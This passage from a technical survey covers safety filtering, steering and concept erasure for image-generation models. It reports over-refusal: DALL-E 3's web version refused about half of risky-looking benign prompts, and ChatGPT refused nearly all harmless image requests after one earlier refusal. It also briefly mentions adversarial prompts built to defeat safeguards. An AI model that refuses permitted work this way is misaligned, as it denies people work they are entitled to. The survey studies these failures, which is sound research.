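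The checker also inherits CLIP's concept associations. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. Boykis (2022) describes a harmless picture of a dolphin that the checker censored. Adding concepts would cover more harms, but each new vector would also have benign images close to it, which the checker could block.

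### Combining the checks

Current services can check images with a model that reasons about a written policy, which makes it easier to cover new kinds of harm. While testing ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine generated images such as infographics. The expert judged a limited number accurate enough to help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI then wrote a version of its biological-risk policy for images, and its monitor now applies this policy to all of the image generator's inputs and outputs.

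The same tests show how much each check contributes. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce violations, and had a separate model grade the images ten times each. It then recorded which of the violating images the checks would have caught, in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode that reasons before it draws:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images that violated policy | 22.0% | 6.7% |
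| Violating images the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violating images the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violating images that either check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |

OpenAI trained the thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones, so it produced far fewer violating images than standard mode. But the checks missed a larger share of the violating images it did produce, presumably because the rewriting had already removed the obvious cases. As a result, the two modes had nearly the same share of generated images that violated policy and would have reached the user, about 0.9% in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode.

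Two checks are most useful when they make different mistakes. In standard mode, the prompt check missed 22.8% of violating images and the image check missed 12.7%. If their misses were unrelated, about 2.9% of violating images would get past both, and 3.9% did. Their misses therefore overlap only a little more than chance, which is a good reason to use both. But the grader is also an AI model, so a harmful image that both it and the checks missed wouldn't appear in the table.

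False alarms also add up. If two checks each wrongly block 3% of benign requests, with little overlap, together they block nearly 6%. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 report no refusal rate for benign prompts, so readers can't tell how many benign requests the extra protection blocks.

### How OVERT was built

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first large benchmark of over-refusal for text-to-image models. It contains 4,600 benign prompts that look risky and 1,785 harmful ones, across nine categories: individual privacy, public organisations' privacy, copyright, discrimination, self-harm, sexual content, illegal activities, unethical or unsafe actions, and violence.

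The researchers made the benign prompts in five steps:

1. They took benign questions that chatbots tend to refuse from an existing dataset, WildGuardMix, and had GPT-4o sort them by category.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash turned the questions into image requests and wrote variations. For violence and discrimination, where the existing questions were too mild or too odd, it wrote new prompts from instructions and examples.
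3. Gemini labelled every prompt as harmful or benign, and the researchers removed the harmful ones.
4. A program removed near-duplicates.
5. The researchers gave each remaining prompt to another model, Chameleon-7B, eight times, and kept the prompts it refused often enough.

For example, a question about James Bond's driving licence became a request for a picture of his driving record. The new request counts as benign because he is fictional, but a filter could misclassify it as a request about a real person.

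Gemini had both written and labelled the prompts, so two of the researchers checked 100 from each category by hand. They agreed with 92.6% to 100% of Gemini's "benign" labels, depending on the category. To make the harmful set, Gemini altered a sample of 1,800 benign prompts, about 200 per category, so that they broke the rules. The researchers checked 200 of these and judged 4.5% to be safe.

The fifth step makes the benchmark harder than everyday use, and harder in some categories than others. Chameleon had to refuse a prompt at least once in eight tries for it to be kept in five of the categories, but all eight times in illegal activities. A high refusal rate in illegal activities may partly reflect this stricter selection. The selection may also be harder on text filters than on a checker that examines only the image, because Chameleon was responding to text.

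### What the systems refused

Cheng and colleagues tested Imagen 3, FLUX1.1-Pro, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an added image checker, and DALL-E 3, which they used both on the web and through its developer interface (API). They instructed DALL-E 3 not to rewrite the prompts and set FLUX to its lowest safety tolerance. They counted a missing or blacked-out image as a refusal. For harmful prompts, they also calculated a safe-response rate, the share of responses that were either refusals or images that at least two of three vision-language models classified as harmless.

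| System | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, web | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

The researchers chose these prompts because they looked risky, so the rates don't mean that DALL-E 3 refused half of ordinary requests. A few of the refusals may have been reasonable, since some benign prompts can lead to harmful images. Stable Diffusion generated images for almost every prompt, and the judges found harmful content in its images for 10.8% of the benign ones. That doesn't explain most of the refusals by the web version of DALL-E 3.

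The averages hide large differences between categories. In this selection, the first number in each cell is the percentage of benign prompts refused and the second is the percentage of harmful ones:

| Category | DALL-E 3, API | DALL-E 3, web | FLUX1.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 9.0 / 74.2 | 10.0 / 57.0 | 35.0 / 92.4 |
| Individual privacy | 7.5 / 55.0 | 88.0 / 93.0 | 14.5 / 10.0 |
| Sexual content | 34.0 / 98.5 | 36.5 / 100.0 | 62.0 / 99.5 |
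| Violence | 15.0 / 53.5 | 34.0 / 69.0 | 86.5 / 97.0 |
| Illegal activities | 42.5 / 48.7 | 74.0 / 67.0 | 72.5 / 58.4 |

A useful filter blocks most harmful requests and allows most benign ones. By this standard, the API did well on self-harm. On individual privacy, the web version refused nearly everything, harmful or benign.

Among prompts about illegal activities, two systems refused benign ones more often than harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues think this may reveal critical flaws in both. The evidence is stronger for FLUX, where the gap was 14 percentage points and the margin of error about nine. The web version's gap was seven points, with a margin of about 13 because the researchers tested it on 100 prompts of each kind.

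Some of this may come from how the benchmark defines harm. In one pair, the benign prompt asks for a video game scene about planning drug smuggling, and the harmful prompt asks for a realistic scene of smugglers doing the same. The realistic scene could be a still from a crime film. If the label depends on whether the prompt mentions a game, a system could reasonably treat both pictures alike. For this category, the researchers also kept only the benign prompts that Chameleon always refused, but they didn't select the harmful prompts that way.

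### Is the trade-off inherent?

Cheng and colleagues found that systems which responded safely to more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more benign ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898, and they describe this as a fundamental trade-off. That figure seems to come from results split by both system and type of harm. Across the five averages above, the correlation is 0.7, and it falls to 0.4 without Stable Diffusion, which refused almost nothing.

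Some correlation would appear even if the filters couldn't tell harmful prompts from benign ones. Refusals count towards both measures, so a service that rejected half of all prompts at random would have 50% over-refusal and a safe-response rate of at least 50%. One that rejected 80% would have more over-refusal and a higher safe-response rate. The correlation therefore doesn't prove that catching harmful prompts requires over-refusal.

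On average, the DALL-E 3 API refused fewer benign prompts than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro and responded safely to more harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the API's text filter, which uses a language model. That is plausible, because telling a fictional person's record from a real one requires understanding the prompt. But the systems also differed in their image models, policies and thresholds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

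The difference between the two versions of DALL-E 3 looks more like a real trade-off. The researchers suspect that both versions used the same filters and that the web version had stricter settings because it served the general public. If so, the stricter settings raised the safe-response rate by 15 points and over-refusal by 33. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the images they prevented would have been and on how many benign requests the service receives for each harmful one.

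Filters that interpret prompts better should refuse fewer benign requests when the wording shows that they are benign, as it does in much of the self-harm category. Where the same picture could serve either purpose, a filter would need information about who is asking and why, and people can lie about that. The API refused benign prompts about illegal activities almost as often as harmful ones (42.5% versus 48.7%), which suggests how hard such cases are. Some of the trade-off between blocking harmful images and allowing benign ones is probably inherent, but much of the over-refusal in these systems was avoidable.

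### Does rewriting rescue benign prompts?

Cheng and colleagues also tried to reduce over-refusal by rewriting prompts. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to make benign prompts from two categories safer while keeping their meaning. Human judges found that 66.2% of the rewritten prompts in the sexual content category and 44.0% in the illegal activities category kept the original meaning. The meaning was often lost when Gemini replaced a sensitive word with a neutral one.

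| Category | Imagen 3 refusals | DALL-E 3 web refusals | FLUX1.1-Pro refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 68.0% → 50.5% | 36.5% → 7.0% | 62.0% → 41.9% |
| Illegal activities | 48.0% → 2.0% | 74.0% → 3.0% | 72.5% → 46.0% |

A lower refusal rate helps the user only if the accepted prompt still asks for what they wanted. The web version of DALL-E 3 accepted 26% of the illegal-activity prompts before rewriting and 97% afterwards. Only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their meaning, so between 41% and 44% were both accepted and faithful, which is still a clear improvement on 26%. Imagen 3 accepted 52% of the original prompts, but at most 44% could have been both accepted and faithful after rewriting, so its users would have been worse off. For sexual content on the web version of DALL-E 3, the range is 59% to 66%, compared with 63.5% before, so rewriting may have made no difference.

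A service could avoid some of this damage by rewriting only the prompts that its filter refuses and leaving the rest unchanged. It could also show the user the new wording and ask for approval. Cheng and colleagues did not test either approach.

### Newer systems and current policies

OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, and the newer ones refuse at very different rates. The neutral prompts in *IMPLICIT-Bench* describe everyday scenes, such as a person sprinting on a track, and leave out the attribute that a stereotype would supply. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of 5,493 requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Most of the requests that Nano Banana 2 didn't fulfill related to race, religion or profession. The researchers derived the scenes from recorded stereotypes and kept those that produced stereotyped pictures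 in another model, so the prompts are more sensitive than typical requests. A missing image could also be a technical failure, but such failures wouldn't be concentrated in a few subjects.

The contrast suggests that Google's service could accept many more of these prompts. It doesn't prove that OpenAI has the better filter, because the benchmark contains no harmful requests and so can't show what each system lets through. *UniSAFE* tested slightly older models on unsafe requests and found that GPT-5 produced harmful results less often than Gemini 2.5 on every type of task, mainly because it refused so many of them. Neither benchmark measures both how often a system refuses harmless requests and how often it produces harmful results.

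A model that rarely refuses requests can still make odd individual decisions. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused a request for a map in a game about escaping from a mental hospital. The paper describes the prompt as harmless and the filter as overzealous.

A filter can also refuse harmless requests because of an earlier request in the conversation. DeVilling (2026), in *The Violation State*, tested the ChatGPT website in November 2025. Each of 30 conversations began with a request to remove a watermark from a copyrighted photograph, which ChatGPT correctly refused. DeVilling then asked in each conversation for images of a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup. ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 harmless requests. In 10 conversations that didn't start with the watermark request, it refused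 none of the 40 harmless requests. It still wrote code on request in the affected conversations, so the problem was limited to images.

The difference is far too large to be chance, and only starting a new conversation seemed to end the refusals. In 13 of the 30 conversations, ChatGPT attributed the refusals to the earlier requests, although a chatbot's account of its own refusals is weak evidence of their cause. One person ran all the tests on one day, and OpenAI may have changed the service since. Taking earlier requests into account can help stop someone from obtaining a forbidden image in stages, but here it seems to have blocked pictures unrelated to the original request.

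Providers differ in their policies as well as their filters. Google Cloud's documentation forbids sexually explicit images, hate speech, harassment, and content that facilitates self-harm, violent extremism, non-consensual intimate imagery or the sexual exploitation of children. Its filters can also block images of children, photorealistic images of celebrities and, depending on the settings, images of any person. The documentation doesn't mention political content or religious satire, which OpenAI tests for.

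Cheng and colleagues allow for such differences by letting a developer change the policy in the instructions that generate their prompts. In one example, crime in a video game no longer counts as benign, while crime in a film or novel still does. Google offers developers who use Imagen a similar choice in the product itself. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, they can set the level of filtering, switch off the generation of people or faces, and see codes and scores that help explain a block.

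Stricter filtering still lets some harmful images through. In OpenAI's adversarial tests, the safeguards for Images 2.0 let through a violating image for 1.6% of prompts, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% for the two Images 2.5 models. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the figures don't show that the newer filters block harmful images better.

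## Steering generation with negative prompts and safety guidance

A service can also accept a risky prompt as written and steer the image while the model generates it. This steering doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer, or anyone running an open-weight model, can adjust it or turn it off for each request.

### Negative prompts

The simplest method is the negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance with text naming the unwanted content:

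$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, n) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, n)\bigr)$$

Here c is the user's prompt, n is the negative text and s is the guidance strength. Imagine that each estimate has only two numbers, one for the requested subject and one for an unwanted attribute. The prompt gives (1.0, 0.6), because the model associates the attribute with the subject, and the empty prompt gives (0, 0). At a strength of 2, ordinary guidance produces (2.0, 1.2). The negative text gives (0.4, 1.0), which is mostly the attribute but includes some of the subject. Guidance away from it produces

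$$(0.4,\,1.0) + 2\,\bigl[(1.0,\,0.6) - (0.4,\,1.0)\bigr] = (1.6,\,0.2)$$

The attribute nearly vanishes, but the subject also weakens, from 2.0 to 1.6, because the two overlap. At the more typical strength of 7.5, ordinary guidance would give (7.5, 4.5) and the negative prompt (4.9, −2.0), so the subject would lose about a third of its strength. The user can't avoid this by changing s, because s controls both how closely the picture follows the prompt and how strongly guidance pushes it away from the negative text.

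Negative prompts avoid the trouble models have with words like "no" and "without", because the formula subtracts the unwanted concept. Abdel Magid and colleagues used one on the pictures of disabled people that nearly always contained a wheelchair, naming the wheelchair as unwanted and emphasising the person and face instead. Their demonstration consists of example pictures, with no count of how often the wheelchair disappeared or what else changed.

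Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, measured how often negative prompts remove everyday objects. They generated pictures from 1,000 captions in each of six collections, had GPT-4V list the objects in them, and then tried to remove those objects with negative prompts. A negative prompt applied at every step removed the object 63% of the time according to GPT-4V and 80% according to human judges. When the researchers applied it only from step 5 to step 15 of 30, the figures fell to 54% and 65%. (The paper's caption swaps the two conditions, but the ratio the paper reports between them fits only this reading.) But the rest of the picture changed less with the shorter application, and people judged the result closer to the original in 88% of comparisons.

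The timing matters because the model processes the prompt and the negative text separately. In one example, the model linked the word "glasses" to the woman's face within the first four steps when the word was in an ordinary prompt, but only at the eighth when it was in a negative prompt. Until the face exists, the negative text has nothing to cancel and can disturb the layout instead. In two examples, a negative prompt applied only in the first few steps even made the unwanted object appear in a picture that would not otherwise have contained it. Ban and colleagues suggest that when the negative prompt pushes away from an object, the model's ordinary estimate moves towards it to compensate, and continues to do so after the negative prompt stops. Negative prompts that started after about step 11 were too late to remove anything, because the shapes had already settled.

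Some fast models can't use negative prompts in the standard way. *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* (2024) reports that applying guidance directly to models that generate in a single step fills their pictures with artefacts, and proposes a different mechanism for these models.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues designed Safe Latent Diffusion to give finer control than a negative prompt. The model makes three estimates at each step: one without a prompt, one with the user's prompt, and one with a safety concept S, which is a text describing what to avoid. Their safety concept lists 20 things, including hate, violence, nudity, blood, theft and weapons. The method subtracts a safety term γ from the ordinary guidance:

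$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \gamma_t\bigr)$$

$$\gamma_t = \mu\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\bigr) + s_m \nu_t$$

The factor μ has a separate value for each number in the latent. Where the prompt's estimate exceeds the safety concept's by at least a threshold λ, μ is zero and the safety guidance has no effect on that number. Elsewhere, μ grows with the gap between the two estimates, up to a limit of 1.

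In the two-number example, suppose the estimate for the safety concept is (0.4, 1.0). Subtracting it from the prompt's estimate gives (0.6, −0.4). With a threshold of 0.01, only the second number falls below the threshold, so the subject keeps its full strength and the result, ignoring momentum, is (2.0, −0.8). With a threshold of 1.0, both numbers fall below it and the result is (1.2, −0.8), so the subject weakens as it would with a negative prompt. In a real latent, no single number stands for "subject" or "attribute", so the threshold separates them less cleanly.

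The other two parts, warm-up and momentum, control timing. During the warm-up, the method applies no safety term, so the overall composition can form first. The momentum ν is a running average of earlier safety terms, and s_m sets how much of it to add. Momentum strengthens the steering where the safety terms keep pushing in the same direction. It also builds up during the warm-up, so the method can act forcefully on unwanted content that has already started to form.

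Schramowski and colleagues tested four settings on their I2P benchmark. They measured image quality separately, as the distance (FID) between real photographs and pictures generated from ordinary captions:

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Threshold | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Weak | 15 | 0 | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.9 |
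| Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.3 |
| Max | 0 | 1.0 | 9% | 18.8 |

Using the safety concept as an ordinary negative prompt gave 18%, about the same as Medium. The researchers think most of the remaining 9% at Max were false alarms from their classifiers. In their experiment with nationalities, the Strong setting reduced the average share of pictures with unrequested nudity from 35% to about 9%, and the share for Japan from over 75% to 12%. The countries with the most nudity before steering still tended to have the most afterwards.

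The loss in quality is harder to judge. The researchers' automatic measure of how well the pictures matched their prompts barely changed. About 63% of human judgments rated the steered picture as good as the original or better, and more than a third rated it worse. The researchers conclude that people slightly preferred the steered pictures, but the 63% figure can't show a preference unless ties are counted separately.

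Later measurements found a larger effect on harmless requests. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested the Max setting on 1,000 ordinary captions. The pictures matched their captions less well, and a score based on questions about the prompt's content fell from 0.80 to 0.72.

### Changing the prompt's embedding

SAFREE, the method that Yoon and colleagues propose, changes the numbers that the text encoder produces from the prompt (its embedding) before they reach the image generator. It has five steps:

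1. The developer describes the unwanted content in a few phrases. The vectors for these phrases define an unsafe subspace, which contains every direction that a mixture of them can produce.
2. SAFREE leaves out each word of the prompt in turn and measures how far the average of the remaining words is from the unsafe subspace. If this distance is more than 1% above the average for leaving out the other words, the word counts as a trigger.
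3. It removes the unsafe part of each trigger word's vector and keeps the rest within the range of the original prompt's vectors.
4. It compares the original and altered embeddings. The more they differ, the more steps of generation use the altered one.
5. It weakens some of the broad visual features that the altered embedding would otherwise exaggerate.

The third step amounts to

$$p_{\text{proj}} = P_I\,(I - P_C)\,p$$

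where p is the word's vector, I − P_C removes the part inside the unsafe subspace, and P_I keeps the result within the space of the prompt. Suppose that a trigger word has the vector (1.0, 0.5) and that the unsafe subspace is the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The part of the word along that direction is (0.6, 0.8), so removing it leaves (0.4, −0.3). None of the unsafe direction remains, but if the first number represented something harmless, more than half of that has gone as well.

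The second step compares a prompt's words with one another rather than with a fixed standard of harm, so even a harmless prompt can contain a word that exceeds the average by 1%. The fourth step limits the damage to benign uses only slightly, because its formula always gives between five and nine steps with the published settings.

Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE mainly on nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. On I2P, the share of prompts that produced nudity fell from 17.8% to 3.4%, compared with 11.5% for Safe Latent Diffusion at its Max setting. Prompts that other researchers had designed to defeat safeguards were harder to block. Across four sets of these prompts, the attack success rate fell from 70–99% to 11–59%. The question-based score on ordinary captions was 0.79, almost as high as without steering. SAFREE also roughly halved unsafe output on two newer models, Stable Diffusion XL and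 Stable Diffusion 3.

In an experiment with artists' styles, SAFREE weakened neighbouring concepts as well as the one it was meant to remove. When it was used to remove Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognised that style in 35% of the pictures, down from 95%, and recognition of the other artists' styles fell from 95% to 85%. The Medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion preserved the other styles better, and GPT-4o recognised them 91% of the time, but it left Van Gogh's style as recognisable as before.

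### One negative prompt for each kind of harm

A single safety concept for violence has to cover bloodshed, gunfights and riots, which look quite different. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, use several learned negative prompts instead. For each broad concept, they wrote 400 prompts that included it and 400 matching prompts that left it out, and generated pictures from both. They grouped the differences between these pictures into 16 clusters and trained one negative prompt for each cluster. The system applies the learned prompt most similar to the user's prompt, or none if the similarity is too weak.

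On I2P, this reduced the share of pictures that a detector flagged from 35.6% to 5.2%, compared with 8.8% for SAFREE, but it changed ordinary pictures more than SAFREE did. When Cai and colleagues raised the number of learned prompts from 1 to 16, harmful content became rarer but the pictures matched their prompts less closely. The similarity test should spare many benign requests from steering. Because it uses only the user's text, it may also skip steering when an innocuous prompt leads to a harmful picture.

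### Example-Based Spatial Guidance

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) also divides harms into narrower families. For each family, a developer prepares phrases for the unwanted content, phrases for a safe alternative, and sample images. For violence, one family covers weapon attacks, and its safe alternatives include a handshake and a calm conversation.

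At each step, the method compares the direction in which the prompt is pushing the picture with the direction of the broad harmful concept. It starts steering once their cosine similarity passes a threshold, and then continues to the end. Next, it makes a mask for each family, showing where in the picture that family's content seems to be forming. Finally, it moves those regions towards the safe alternative:

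$$\tilde{\epsilon}_{\text{safe}} = \tilde{\epsilon} + s_h \sum_f M_f \odot \bigl(d_f^{\text{safe}} - d_f^{\text{harm}}\bigr)$$

Here M_f is the mask for family f, s_h is the steering strength, and each d is the model's estimate for the safe or harmful phrases minus its estimate without a prompt. In the two-number example, suppose the harmful direction is (0.4, 1.0) and the safe one is (0.5, 0). Subtracting the harmful direction from the safe one gives (0.1, −1.0), and adding this to ordinary guidance gives (2.1, 0.2). The attribute falls as far as it did with the negative prompt, but the subject keeps its strength because the safe direction contains it too.

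Kil and colleagues also changed how they scored the results. An ordinary harm classifier answers only yes or no, and they found that such classifiers often rate meaningless noise as safe. They instead had a vision-language model sort pictures into four groups: safe, partly safe, a full violation, or not relevant. For nudity, "not relevant" meant that the picture contained no person. The model agreed with people on about 83% of the pictures they judged. On 1,000 prompts designed to produce nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the results were as follows, with a separate measure of how far ordinary pictures moved from the unsteered model's:

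| Method | Safe or partly safe | Full violation | No person | Change to ordinary pictures (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35.9% | 63.8% | 0.3% | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 49.0% | 46.1% | 4.9% | 18.5 |
| SAFREE | 75.4% | 20.2% | 4.4% | 9.0 |
| Example-Based Spatial Guidance | 84.2% | 15.4% | 0.4% | 6.3 |

The new method stopped more violations than the two older ones, removed the person from the picture less often, and changed ordinary pictures less. Its settings were tuned for each kind of harm, which probably helped.

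The researchers also tested the 60 most toxic prompts from each of I2P's seven categories. With the new method, an average of 73.6% of pictures were safe or partly safe, compared with 54.5% for SAFREE and 35.0% without steering. These averages are less certain than the nudity results. In the illegal activity category, the grader marked 38% of pictures from the Weak setting of Safe Latent Diffusion as not relevant, but only 3% of those made without steering. Such a mild setting is unlikely to have changed the subject of a third of the pictures, so something else may have affected the grading. When each system had to suppress all seven categories at once, the new method's average stayed at about 73%, while SAFREE's fell to 42%.

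### Harms in words and harms in pictures

The masks combine two signals. A text signal marks regions that match a family's phrases, and an image signal marks regions that resemble its sample pictures. Kil and colleagues tested each one alone:

| Category | Both signals | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 58.3% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Violence | 88.3% | 71.7% | 86.7% |
| Hate | 66.7% | 55.0% | 66.7% |
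| Harassment | 63.3% | 65.0% | 40.0% |
| Illegal activity | 46.7% | 45.0% | 31.7% |
| Average of all seven | 73.6% | 65.0% | 65.7% |

The researchers conclude that a text signal alone misses metaphorical harms, where the prompt avoids explicit words but the picture is still recognisable, and that an image signal alone misses harms that the prompt states but that have no single typical appearance. The averages are good evidence for using both signals, since a gap of eight points over 420 prompts is unlikely to be chance. The explanation is less secure, because each category has only 60 prompts and the researchers compared categories of harm, not metaphorical prompts with literal ones.

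Metaphorical prompts remain difficult to steer on newer models. On a set of prompts that describe harmful scenes indirectly, the method raised the share of safe or partly safe pictures from 26% to 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 and from 37% to 80% for FLUX.1-dev. For violent scenes on Stable Diffusion 3, however, 72% of the steered pictures were still full violations.

The extra estimates also slow generation. On one graphics card, a picture took 14.0 seconds, compared with 8.7 for SAFREE and 2.6 without steering. Cutting generation from 50 steps to 10 reduced the time to 2.8 seconds and the average on I2P to about 60%, which is still higher than SAFREE's at 50 steps. Preparing the examples seems to be less of a burden, since a pack that used only the names of the families as its unwanted phrases averaged 71.0%.

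### When steering changes a benign request

Steering is most likely to preserve a request when the model added the unwanted content and the picture makes sense without it, as with a weapon in the background of a street scene. The timing and location of the steering also matter. When Kil and colleagues applied their method at every step, without waiting for signs of harm, ordinary pictures matched their prompts less well and harmful prompts gave fewer safe results.

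Steering is more likely to spoil a benign request when the user needs the unwanted concept in the picture. The safety concept of Safe Latent Diffusion includes both blood and weapons, but a nursing textbook may need a picture of a wound and a history book a picture of a battle. The formula doesn't take a picture's purpose into account. Schramowski and colleagues describe how their settings affected nude figures: Medium tended to add something like a bikini, and the stronger settings added progressively more clothing, up to a dress. An art student who asked for a life-drawing reference would get a different picture, with no indication why.

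The published tests mostly measure side effects on captions of everyday scenes, which are clearly benign. None of these papers reports results on benign prompts that look risky, like those in OVERT, although these are the requests that steering is most likely to alter.

A service could at least tell users when it has steered a picture. Schramowski and colleagues urge anyone who uses their method to state what it suppresses. They also point out that if a service fills the negative prompt with its own safety text, users can no longer enter theirs. For example, someone illustrating an article about disability might name wheelchairs in a negative prompt to get more varied pictures. But if a service added the same negative prompt to every request, a wheelchair user who asked for a portrait in her own chair might get a picture without it.

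## Erasing a concept from a trained model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the steering. Concept erasure tries to address this problem by changing the model's weights. The developer names a target set of concepts to remove and, in some methods, a preserve set to leave intact. Most methods don't need a set of training images and take between a few seconds and two hours.

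### Fine-tuning away from the target

The usual starting point is ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built from the arithmetic of guidance. They make two copies of a model, freeze one and train the other by repeating four steps:

1. The copy in training partly generates a picture from the target's name, such as "Van Gogh".
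2. The frozen copy estimates the noise in that picture twice, once with the name and once without a prompt.
3. The difference between the two estimates is what the name contributes. Subtracting it from the unprompted estimate gives a goal that points away from the target.
4. Training adjusts the first copy so that its estimate for the name matches this goal.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026), which extends erasure to flow-matching models, gives the loss in full. In the notation used earlier, it is

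$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\bigl\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \bigl(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)]\bigr) \bigr\rVert^2\right]$$

where θ* is the frozen copy, θ is the copy in training, c is the target's name and η is the strength. With η = 0, the model would learn to treat the name as an empty prompt. ESD normally uses η = 1, which goes past neutral. If the frozen copy's estimate is (0.4, 1.0) with the name and (0, 0) without it, the goal is (−0.4, −1.0). The effect resembles a negative prompt that nobody can switch off.

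The effect of erasure depends on which weights are trained as well as on the strength. Training only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) mostly affects prompts that name the target, so it suits erasing an artist's style. Training the other layers (ESD-u) weakens the concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. This suits erasing nudity, which often appears in images without being requested, but using ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style also made images in other artists' styles somewhat less distinctive.

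On the I2P prompts, ESD-u reduced the number of images with exposed body parts by 83%, from 796 to 134. Raising η to 10 increased the reduction to 92%, but also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

ESD-u was less effective at erasing whole classes of objects. The researchers erased ten classes, each from a separate copy of the model. When the models were prompted for the erased class, a classifier recognized it in 13% of images on average, down from 78%. Recognition of the other nine classes also fell, from 78% to 63%. The model with churches erased still produced them in 54% of the images meant to show them, and sometimes only the crosses were missing. Erasing the French horn worked almost perfectly, but recognition of the other classes fell from 76% to 49%.

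### Solving for new weights

Fine-tuning isn't the only option, because the layers that turn a prompt's words into keys and values are simple matrices. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new matrices directly. Their method, UCE, takes less than a minute. It looks for the matrix W that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

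Here E is the target set, P is the preserve set and each c is a concept's text vector. The first sum makes each target produce the output v* of a replacement, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for nudity. The second keeps the output for everything in the preserve set as it was. The solution is

$$W = \Bigl(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^T\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\Bigr)^{-1}$$

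The inverse doesn't exist if the two sets contain too few concepts. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a later refinement of UCE, describes an additional term that guarantees the inverse exists and also helps preserve other concepts.

An invented example shows what the preserve set does. Suppose that text vectors have two numbers and that the layer multiplies them by the weights (1, 0.5) and adds the results. The target (1, 0) gives 1, a related concept (0.8, 0.6) gives 1.1, and an unrelated one (0, 1) gives 0.5. To make the target give 0 with the smallest change, the developer sets the weights to (0, 0.5). This leaves the unrelated concept at 0.5 but cuts the related one to 0.3. If the preserve set includes the related concept, the weights become (0, 1.83) instead. This keeps the related concept at 1.1 but raises the unrelated one, which is not in the set, to 1.83.

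Real text vectors have hundreds of numbers, which leaves far more room to change one concept without disturbing another, but that room is limited. "Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models" (UCE) reports an experiment with 1,000 artists that erased some and put the rest in the preserve set. After 100 erasures, ordinary pictures matched their captions almost as well as before, and the FID had risen only from 14.5 to 15.1. After 500, the FID was 72.4. The paper suggests that a model needs a minimum number of artists to produce good images at all.

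On the ten object classes, UCE did better than ESD-u even without a preserve set. Recognition of the erased class fell to 3%, while recognition of the others stayed at about 80%. UCE was weaker on nudity, reducing detections by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u in the same test. UCE changes only how the model responds to words, so it's less suited to content that the prompt doesn't mention.

The same equation can weaken an association without erasing anything. To balance the gender of a profession, UCE adds some of the vectors for "male" and "female" to the profession's output, generates test pictures, and adjusts the amounts until the shares of men and women are close to the desired ones. It then moves that profession to the preserve set and continues with the others. Across 35 professions, the average deviation from an even split fell from 67% to 22% of the desired share. However, making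 professions more racially diverse could make them less balanced by gender. The researchers found that 96 of 100 pictures of "a native american person" showed men.

### Later methods

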